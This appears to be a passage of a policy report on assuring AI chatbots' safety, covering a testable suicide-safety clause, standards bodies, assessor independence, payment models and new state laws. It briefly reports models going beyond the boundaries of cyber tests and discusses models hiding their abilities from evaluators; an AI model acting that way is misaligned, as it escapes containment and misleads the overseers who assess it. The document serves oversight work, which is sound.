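> (1) This clause covers the version named in the certificate, in English, for users in the United States, with the same filters and standing instructions that ordinary users get. (2) In its first reply after a user expresses suicidal intent, the chatbot shall ask whether the user is in immediate danger and give the number of a crisis line that answers calls in the United States. (3) The chatbot shall not give a method of suicide or a lethal dose at any point. (4) The assessor shall run 500 conversations from a private set. Clinicians shall write the set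 and mark in advance the message in which suicidal intent first appears. In at least half of the conversations, this shall be the fortieth message or later. (5) Two clinicians shall grade each conversation separately, and a third shall settle disagreements. (6) The chatbot passes if it never breaks rule 3 and breaks rule 2 in no more than five conversations. (7) The company shall have the test repeated after any change to the model, filters or standing instructions, and at least every six months.

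The differences are mostly in individual words.

| Vague wording | Why an assessor can't test it | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| "should" | ISO's drafting rules use it for recommendations, which nobody can fail | "shall", which ISO uses for requirements |
| "appropriately" | Psychiatrists disagree about what a good reply looks like | Ask about immediate danger; give no method or lethal dose |
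| "users in distress" | Each assessor would decide who counts | Conversations that clinicians marked in advance |
| "suitable resources" | A link to a general health page might qualify | The number of a crisis line that answers calls in the United States |
| "in a timely manner" | There is no deadline | The first reply after the user expresses intent |

The checkable version still relies on human judgement, but mostly before the test. Clinicians decide what counts as suicidal intent when they write the test conversations, including those in which a user only hints at it, so the company can't argue after a failure that the user was never really at risk. The clause also requires clinicians to grade the replies, because Bentley and colleagues found that AI judges miss some of the harmful ones.

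The 500 conversations and the limit of five failures are placeholders. The right numbers depend on how rare a failure the test needs to catch and how much harm that failure could do.

The clause would also do fairly well against the Commission's checklist for European standards. Under that checklist, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, others must be able to reproduce the tests, and the requirements must concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. (EN 18286 doesn't fit the last criterion well, since Article 17 itself requires a management system.) The private test set is a weakness on reproducibility, because outsiders can't reproduce a test they can't see. Drafters could allow a second assessor to use the same set under a confidentiality agreement.

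A more serious objection is that checkable clauses favour things that are easy to count. A chatbot could pass this clause with a cold, scripted message that makes a desperate user close the window. NIST accepts in its outline that some objectives can't be turned into testable criteria. The drafters could cover warmth and tact in a separate recommendation, worded with "should", and ask the clinicians for comments that don't affect the verdict. That is better than leaving them out, but a company in a hurry will work on the clauses that decide whether it passes.

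### Who should write it

Four kinds of organisation could write the chatbot standard. Consensus bodies such as ISO and CEN have established procedures for comments and votes, and governments and courts already know their work. Government institutes don't sell AI products and can consult widely, but they depend on political support and public money. Industry groups know the systems best and can move quickly, as the AI Underwriting Company did with AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. Manheim and colleagues propose a fourth option, a permanent audit standards board to write and update standards for how assessors examine AI.

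Industry groups have a head start in writing standards. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord itself contains no technical standards for what an auditor must test, according to the National Law Review, so those meetings could have a lot of influence. Manheim and colleagues would object to leaving the work to industry. They compare a developer that sets its own standards to a business that refuses an outside audit because it has checked its own accounts.

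#### Capture by the companies

Companies can influence consensus bodies too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that corporations are writing the rules for their own AI products behind closed doors, including rules meant to protect fundamental rights. Of the 143 JTC 21 members the campaign group counted, 55% represented companies (54) or consultancies (24), according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025).

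The Commission disputes this account. It cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also argues that the work needs people with technical knowledge of the industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. If the Commission applied the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, AI providers couldn't take part.

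Outsiders can't easily tell which count is right because the questionnaire results are behind a login, the membership list omits professional affiliations, and the Commission holds no official statistics. In November, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more transparency. Publishing members' affiliations would be a simple way to settle at least the argument about numbers.

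The Commission is right that companies need to be involved. An engineer who has built a chatbot's filters knows where they fail, and a test written without that knowledge might be easy to pass. But the pass mark decides how much risk the public has to accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) found that technical standards were unlikely to answer the hard legal and political questions in the AI Act. It would be better for a legislature or regulator to set the level of safety and for a technical committee to write the test.

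#### Slowness

JTC 21's first standard took legal effect under the Act more than five years after the committee was created. Manheim and colleagues note that ChatGPT's underlying model and modes of interaction changed within a year, and they expect a standard written today to be insufficient a year later.

One option is to shorten the procedure, as CEN and CENELEC did. The law firm CMS reports that they cut the number of stages before publication, among other measures, and that several committee members warned the measures could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A government can also write specifications itself. The AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate, although in February 2026 the Commission preferred to fill the gaps with guidance. NIST's approach of preparing drafts beforehand is more promising in principle,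 but NIST took 16 months to produce its first public draft, which covered the easier of its two topics.

An audit standards board would try to keep its standards current by issuing new guidance whenever products changed, much as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for American company accounts. Manheim and colleagues favour standards that state principles, such as openness about how a developer trained a model, supported by more detailed rules that the board could revise often. For the chatbot, the rule against giving methods could stay the same for years while clinicians replaced the test conversations every few months.

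Manheim and colleagues want companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies to decide together how to fund and govern the board, and whether it should also accredit auditors. They accept that the board wouldn't by itself prevent capture. If developers paid for it and helped choose its members, it could have the same problem as an industry group. A board with public funding and a narrow job, such as keeping test methods up to date, looks more useful than one with power over every part of AI auditing.

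#### Thin participation by outsiders

Most experts the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed described prohibitive barriers to civil society groups taking part in writing standards, including the time it takes. A charity for bereaved families usually can't afford to pay someone to attend meetings for several years, as a large company can.

European law gives special rights to officially recognised organisations representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. According to slides from CEN-CENELEC (2026), these organisations can join working groups as experts, comment on drafts and file formal opinions that every voter sees, but they are only observers in the technical committees.

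The Commission replies that these organisations receive EU money and have influence. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC, for standards work on all subjects. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, and the small-business organisation SBS leads the group that produced EN 18286. This is decent evidence that outside groups can influence standards when someone pays for their time. But the environmental group ECOS mostly monitors the AI work, and the Commission acknowledges that long procedures, costs and a lack of standards expertise still hold these groups back.

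Asking people for less time would help more of them contribute. NIST accepts comments by email and invites organisations to host listening sessions, so people can contribute without joining a committee. For the chatbot, people who have survived a suicide attempt could spend an afternoon reading the test conversations and pointing out which ones sound false. That would probably improve the test more than having them attend two years of meetings.

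### The antitrust limit

Competitors who write a standard together are making an agreement, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept that a safety standard can benefit buyers, and they weigh those benefits against any harm to competition.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety code for boilers. A company called McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel began selling a rival device with a time delay and won over an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee for that part of the code. He, his colleagues and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society whether a time delay was acceptable,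 and the chairman then prepared the answer. The reply, sent on the society's letterhead, suggested that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it against Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the society was liable under antitrust law because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority.

The problem arose because people with a stake in the outcome controlled how the boiler code was interpreted, not because of the code's text. An AI standards body should therefore expect similar problems if an employee of one developer can rule on whether a competitor's safeguard complies.

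*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on a private safety code. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and wanted the National Electrical Code to approve it. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote against the proposal. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube argued that the law protected its campaign as an attempt to influence governments, since many of them adopt the code as law. The US Supreme Court disagreed by 7–2. It accepted that private standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with an economic interest from biasing the result, but the packed vote did not meet those conditions.

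On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over a different kind of alleged agreement, as Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

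An agreement to delay products restricts what customers can buy, so it is riskier under antitrust law than an agreement on how to test them. A standard could require every chatbot to pass a suicide-safety test before release and let each company release its chatbot as soon as it passes. The standard could still harm competition if large developers made the test needlessly expensive and small rivals couldn't afford it. Drafters can reduce this risk by inviting those rivals to take part, recording the safety evidence for each requirement, and keeping prices and release dates out of the discussion. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 limits the antitrust damages that standards bodies can face if they notify the government of their work, but it doesn't extend that protection to the companies taking part.

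## Choosing the assessor and keeping it independent

The six companies in the White House accord have to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, but California's criteria for a qualified AI assessor aren't due until January 2028. For now, companies and anyone who relies on an assessor's report have to judge for themselves whether the assessor is good enough.

### What to check before the appointment

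An assessor must be able to find problems and free to report them. Suppose the chatbot company proposes an evaluator. A school district deciding whether to trust the result could ask about six things.

| Check | What to ask for | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Names and experience of the people who will do the work | The famous experts in the brochure won't be on the team |
| Ownership | Owners, major donors, and shares that staff hold in AI companies | The lead tester owns shares in the chatbot company |
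| Income from the client | The client's share of last year's income | Losing this client would mean layoffs |
| Other services | Any consulting or software the evaluator sells to the client | The evaluator designed the chatbot's crisis filter |
| Staff moves | Who has worked for the client, and who is discussing a job there | The lead tester has an interview next month |
| Freedom to publish | The contract's terms on publication and editing | The client can suppress the report |

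Competence is the hardest quality to check from outside. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, complains that clients can't tell which firms are equipped for this work. Fathom campaigns for government-designated assessors and Brown's firm could become one, so both have an interest in making this claim. It is still plausible, because few firms combine audit practice with technical knowledge of AI. Assessing the chatbot also requires clinicians. One check would be to give each candidate conversations in which clinicians have already identified the failures, and count how many the candidate finds.

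Individual assessors can have conflicts of interest, just as their firms can. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many skilled testers come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time. An evaluator that excluded all of them might have nobody left who understands the models, but it could at least keep them from assessing their former employer's products.

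Buyers probably give too little thought to the right to publish. Imagine that an unsafe chatbot has a 30% chance of passing any one evaluator's test. If the company hires three evaluators whose errors are unrelated, its chance of getting at least one pass is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If it can withhold the other reports, it can mislead readers with a pass from an honest and competent evaluator. To prevent this, the contract could require the evaluator to announce the assessment before it starts and to publish the verdict once the company has had time to fix dangerous flaws.

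### Why a client's assessor tends to be lenient

The prospect of repeat business can give an evaluator a reason to be lenient, even without a bribe. Suppose it charges the chatbot company $300,000 a year and expects three renewals. A failing report would put $900,000 of future income at risk, while a generous one would hurt the evaluator only if someone discovered the mistake, which might take years or never happen.

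Competition can make this worse. Suppose one evaluator offers 500 long conversations graded by clinicians and another offers 50 short ones at a fifth of the price. The company has reason to choose the second because it is cheaper and less likely to find problems. Even if both evaluators are honest, the one with the weaker test gets the work, and other evaluators learn that weaker tests sell.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites some evidence of this from credit ratings. Researchers compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The paper also cites work suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically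 impossible to stay impartial, even if they mean to.

But evaluators also have a reputation to protect. One that approves a chatbot shortly before a publicised death may lose the trust of schools and insurers. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can be a stronger incentive in markets with only a few auditors, as AI has now. However, they think recent American history shows that it isn't enough without oversight.

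### A field trial in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors, who measured emissions in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked fairly strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report.

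Almost nobody believed the audit reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. The other group's audits changed in four ways:

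1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days.
4. **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

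The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with a second measurement in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. For particulates, a form of air pollution, they reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of back-check readings were over it. Auditors reported 73% of factories as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, while back-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

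Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at factories they had been assigned to than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement can't be due to better firms joining the new system.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary), or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the study authors' research network. This result is less solid than the one on false reports. It came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and it shrinks by almost half if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance.

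Only the worst polluters responded, probably because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a reading exceeded it by less than 50%.

A parallel experiment supports this explanation. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, report preliminary results from doubling government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The authors think this was because a citation was still several steps away from a penalty.

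The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which is weaker evidence that the bonuses helped by themselves. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A higher fee without back-checks would just be extra profit, and back-checks would do less if a reputation for leniency still won contracts.

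Gujarat adopted much of the scheme in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and factories pay a fixed price. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the revised scheme also provides for academic experts to recheck the auditors' work. The trial didn't test this version, in which factories pay for the audits, but a factory that can't choose its auditor or negotiate the fee has much less influence over the auditor.

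### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that chooses its evaluator has much the same incentive to pick a lenient one as the factories in Gujarat had, and outsiders usually can't see how carefully the evaluator worked. In Gujarat, most reports were worthless even though the scheme had certification rules, time limits and the threat of expulsion. An AI scheme with similar rules shouldn't get much credit until someone checks the assessors' results.

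Back-checks are often possible in AI, but they are harder than having a second engineer measure the same chimney with the same instrument. A second evaluator can repeat a chatbot test only if the company preserves the tested version, with its filters and standing instructions, and the first evaluator shares its method. The chatbot's replies vary from run to run, so the second result should be close to the first but need not be identical. For the suicide test, clinicians could regrade a random 20% of the conversations and run some new ones.

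For loss of control, a back-check has no reliable result to compare against. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities, neither has a measurement that shows who is right. Bonuses for accuracy would then reward evaluators for agreeing with the checker, who may be wrong.

Random assignment also needs enough assessors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms served a few hundred factories, and an audit took about a day per season. Frontier AI has few developers and few evaluators who know the models well, and an evaluator may need weeks to understand a new system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, which would suit AI better than an annual draw.

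The biggest difference may be enforcement. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the factories in the sample. A chatbot company that receives an honest failing report under a voluntary scheme may lose some customers, or may keep the report private. Better assessors would make reports more truthful, but a separate mechanism would have to impose consequences for a bad report.

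### What happened in company accounts

Clients still pay their financial auditors, but a public body oversees the auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, and Koivula and Tlaie argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. After Enron and another scandal at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

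The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Firms that audit public companies must register with the board. It sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work, investigates misconduct and imposes fines. It inspects the largest firms every year. The act also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Congress didn't adopt mandatory rotation of audit firms, although three former chairmen of the commission testified in favour of it, as Duflo and colleagues note.

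More than twenty years later, inspectors still find a lot of poor work. In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% the year before. The rate at the four largest firms was 20%. A serious deficiency means the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The board picks many audits because they are riskier, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

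These figures are better read as evidence that even an old profession with licences, detailed standards and large fines produces many weak audits than as a sign that oversight has failed. The public knows about the weak audits only because inspectors reopen the files. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for AI assessments, because no organisation routinely inspects them.

### Who should pay

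Four payment models are under discussion for AI. They differ in who pays the assessor and who chooses it, and who chooses probably matters more.

| Model | Who chooses | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | The developer | Quick to arrange, and the developer bears the cost | The assessor depends on the company it judges |
| Pooled fund | The fund | No direct payment from developer to assessor | Developers may influence the fund |
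| Insurer pays | The insurer | The insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk | It cares mostly about losses it covers |
| State assigns | A public agency, perhaps by lot | The developer can't shop for leniency | The agency may choose badly or lack qualified assessors |

#### Client pays

Most commercial assurance works this way, including the product testing described earlier. Its defenders can argue that public money is scarce and that developers should pay for the risks they create. Three measures can limit the damage: banning fees that depend on the result, making the assessor disclose its income from the client, and having a third party recheck some of the work. The first two are inexpensive, but the assessor still hopes the client will rehire it. Only rechecking gives the assessor reason to worry that a lenient report will be caught.

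#### Pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimated in 2025 that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies.

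They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, should convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. One objection is that the industry would then be paying its own examiners through an intermediary. They would address this by giving civil society a role in governing the fund, publishing criteria for assessors and creating a protected channel for reporting interference. That would help, but a voluntary fund is still vulnerable if its largest contributor can leave after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would fix this. The PCAOB is a precedent, since it gets most of its money from fees that public companies must pay.

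#### Insurer pays

An insurer that covers the chatbot company has a direct reason to want an accurate assessment, since it will pay some of the claims. Combining insurance with inspection is also an old practice. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the German inspection organisations that now test products ranging from cars to medical devices.

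An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million gains nothing directly from preventing losses above that amount. It may also keep its findings private, or assess a large customer leniently to sell more policies. Koivula and Tlaie add that the worst AI risks are global and systemic, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. Insurer-paid assessment therefore seems better suited to chatbots and data leakage than to biological weapons.

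#### State assigns

In the option closest to the Gujarat trial, a state agency would keep a list of qualified assessors for each type of product and draw one for the chatbot company, which would pay a published fee.

Developers could reasonably object that a random draw might give them an incompetent assessor, or one that leaks trade secrets. To guard against incompetence, the agency could draw only from assessors it has tested on that type of product. To protect trade secrets, it could let a developer reject one name if the developer gives reasons. A fixed fee is harder to set, because a small chatbot and a frontier model need very different amounts of work, and a fee that is too low would lead assessors to skip measurements again, as they did in Gujarat. The agency could set fees by type of test and revise them every year.

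A company can pay for its own assessment without much harm if someone else chooses the assessor, fixes the price and checks the work. That arrangement would suit the chatbot, which several firms could test. For frontier models, a pooled fund with multi-year assignments is more realistic until there are more evaluators.

### California's registry and designation rules

California passed two laws in September 2026 that define who may assess AI. Both let the client choose and pay.

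#### AB 1405

From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A purely voluntary test of a chatbot's replies might therefore not count as one.

Registration mostly requires disclosure. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must list the laws it audits against and any accreditations it holds, and explain its procedures and the standards it uses. The law doesn't require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registering it, and the registry must carry a notice that a listing isn't an endorsement. A school district could look up an evaluator's background in the registry, but shouldn't treat registration as evidence of quality.

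The conduct rules are more demanding:

- **Conflicts.** An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- **Own work.** It can't audit a system or control that it materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- **Former employees.** It can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
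- **Future employees.** An individual can't seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
- **Competence.** The team as a whole must have the skills that the audit requires.
- **Records.** The auditor must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years.
- **Whistleblowers.** It can't stop employees from reporting violations to the authorities, or punish them for it.

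The rule on future employment is weak. Earlier drafts barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators removed that ban. A tester can now start negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the chatbot audit ends. Even if nobody mentions a job during the audit, a tester who hopes for one has a reason to be agreeable. A 12-month wait seems a reasonable requirement for a credible audit, though the drafters may have worried that a longer ban would deter people from joining a small profession.

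The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards. Those standards are well developed on independence, though they weren't written for testing chatbots. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against the accountants.

Enforcement relies on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer it to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The law doesn't set up routine inspections like the PCAOB's. Clients who received a lenient report have no reason to complain, so the agency may never hear about the audits that most need checking. However, the agency can adopt regulations and further professional standards, and the ten-year record rule would keep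 records available for any future inspections.

#### SB 813

SB 813 creates a higher tier by letting the same agency designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable measures. The framework is voluntary and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to work out how designation will operate.

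The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider at least whether an applicant can assess risks and identify the metrics and methods for doing so, whether it has enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from the control of the company it assesses. An applicant must also submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. SB 813 goes further than AB 1405 because it requires the agency to judge the assessor's competence.

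An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The chatbot company couldn't offer $300,000 for a pass and $100,000 for a fail. It could still pay $300,000 either way and hire a different assessor next year if it disliked the report. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that an assessor's fear of losing the client can do plenty of harm by itself.

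The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, failure to follow appropriate standards and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence. A reader could then see, for instance, that an IVO had become dependent on one developer.

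Companies don't have to hire an IVO, and an audit under the law's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in court. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will help shape the rules for their own assessors. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessment but called the California laws a step in the right direction, CIO Dive reported. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the same outlet that she expects mandatory audits to follow. If audits become mandatory, the details the agency settles by 2028 will matter much more.

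### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows the state's Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five IVOs for a pilot. The relevant section takes effect on October 1, 2027, and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031.

Each evaluator that applies must name the harms it wants to prevent and propose an acceptable level of risk for each, with measurable targets. For example, it could propose that a chatbot may omit a crisis line in no more than 1% of test conversations. It must also explain how it will keep monitoring approved models, avoid conflicts of interest, and respond when a company materially changes a model.

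This design could produce useful experiments, since five organisations might try five different tests. But it also lets an assessor propose the standard that its customers must meet. Those customers will probably be paying the assessor, and a lenient definition of acceptable risk could attract more of them. The department protects against this mainly by refusing weak applications. It can also revoke an approval later, for instance if a material flaw in the IVO's methods leads to a verified model causing the kind of harm the programme was meant to prevent. The possibility of revocation gives an IVO a stake in what happens after it verifies a model, an incentive mostly missing from California's criteria.

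In return, companies can use a verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but only for a risk within the approved scope. They can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains that companies also lose this benefit if they acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction it required.

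The department must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, only 15 months after the section takes effect. By then it may know how many companies took part, but probably not whether verification prevented any injuries.

Virginia has commissioned a study before creating a framework for IVOs. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible. The commission must look at the risks of AI used in the state, whether anyone can measure them, what standards exist, what other states do and how much a framework would cost. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider licensing and which agency could run it. The report was due on November 1, 2026, but it is unclear whether the commission has delivered it.

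### ISO/IEC 42006 and ordinary accreditation

Companies can already find an accredited assessor for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies to it. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, by adding AI-specific rules, such as what auditors need to know and how much time an audit should take. The general standard bars a certifier from selling management-system consultancy, so the firm that wrote the chatbot company's AI policy couldn't go straight on to certify the company.

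National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check certifiers against these standards. They review a certifier's files, visit its offices and watch its auditors work with a client, then return at intervals. These checks give outsiders more reason for confidence than California's registry does, because the registry depends largely on what auditors disclose about themselves.

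But accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 shows only that a certifier can audit a company's management system, not that it can simulate a suicidal teenager over forty messages. The closest standard for that kind of testing is ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. An accreditor could use it to check whether an evaluator's clinicians grade consistently, whether the evaluator keeps its test conversations private, and whether repeated tests give similar results. The accreditor would need its own experts on chatbots and suicide to do this properly.

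Accreditation bodies also charge the assessors they oversee, which creates the same conflict of interest one level up. European countries limit the problem by having a single national accreditation body each, so an assessor that fails can't easily find a more lenient one in its own country. The United States has several competing bodies. A state that relies on accreditation should therefore name the accreditors it accepts and occasionally have someone repeat a few of the tests that their accredited assessors have passed.

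## Carrying out the assessment and reporting the result

A competent and independent assessor can still mislead people if it checks the wrong claim or sees too little evidence. Suppose the chatbot company has hired an evaluator for six weeks. The two must first agree on what the evaluator will check, because "our chatbot is safe" is too vague to confirm or refute.

### Agreeing the claims and the terms

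The company puts forward three claims:

1. Version 4.2 of the chatbot passes the suicide-safety clause.
2. Ordinary users get the version that the evaluator tests, with the same filters and standing instructions.
3. A clinician grades every complaint about a reply on suicide or self-harm within five days.

Tests can establish whether the chatbot meets the clause, but the evaluator needs records and interviews to find out what staff do with complaints.

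The scope of an assessment needs as much care as its claims. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", where an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from correct findings about the part it examined. For example, the evaluator might test the main chatbot while the company sells schools a version with weaker filters. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A chatbot that never states a lethal dose on its own might repeat one from a web page once the company adds a search tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits of frontier developers to cover the whole organisation. That would be excessive for a six-week chatbot evaluation, which can stay narrow if the first page of its report lists what it left out.

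The contract should specify what the evaluator may see, how quickly the company must answer requests, what the company may redact and who resolves disputes. The evaluator should write down its methods and pass criteria before it sees any results, so that neither side can adjust them afterwards. The evaluator also needs the right to widen its inquiry, since important problems may emerge only during the work.

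Contracts for testing AI agents also need a term on containment. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (August 2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Evaluators sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so the contract should name who isolates the model, who monitors it and who can stop the test.

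### What the evaluator needs to see

Auditors classify access to a model by how much of it they can examine. With black-box access, they send messages and read the replies. With white-box access, they can examine everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its training data. Grey-box access is anything in between. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have.

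Access to the model is only one of six main kinds of evidence, and each supports claims that the others can't.

| Evidence | What the assessor does with it | What it can't confirm without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Runs its own tests, with safeguards on and off | That the chatbot behaves as the company claims |
| Internal test results | Repeats a sample and looks for tests the company left out | That the company reported its results accurately and didn't pick the best ones |
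| Training and deployment records | Compares the tested version with the one on sale | That the result applies to the product people use |
| Incident logs | Follows complaints from arrival to repair | That the company notices failures and fixes them |
| Governance minutes | Checks who approved a release and what they knew | That managers followed their own release rules |
| Staff testimony | Asks how people make decisions in practice | That daily work matches the written procedure |

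The evaluator should test the chatbot with its filters, to see what users get, and without them, to see how much its safety depends on the filters. If the underlying model readily states lethal doses, a small change to a filter could be dangerous, so the evaluator should set a short expiry date for the result.

Assessors also rely on written statements from the company. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. A checklist covers matters an assessor has no time to investigate, and takes little effort. But the assessor is still taking the company's word, so its report should list those statements separately from the facts it checked.

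If a company refuses to hand over something auditors ask for and has no good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do. If the chatbot company won't show its complaint log, the evaluator should report that the company made a claim about complaints and wouldn't let anyone check it, rather than leave the claim out of the report.

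### Protecting secrets

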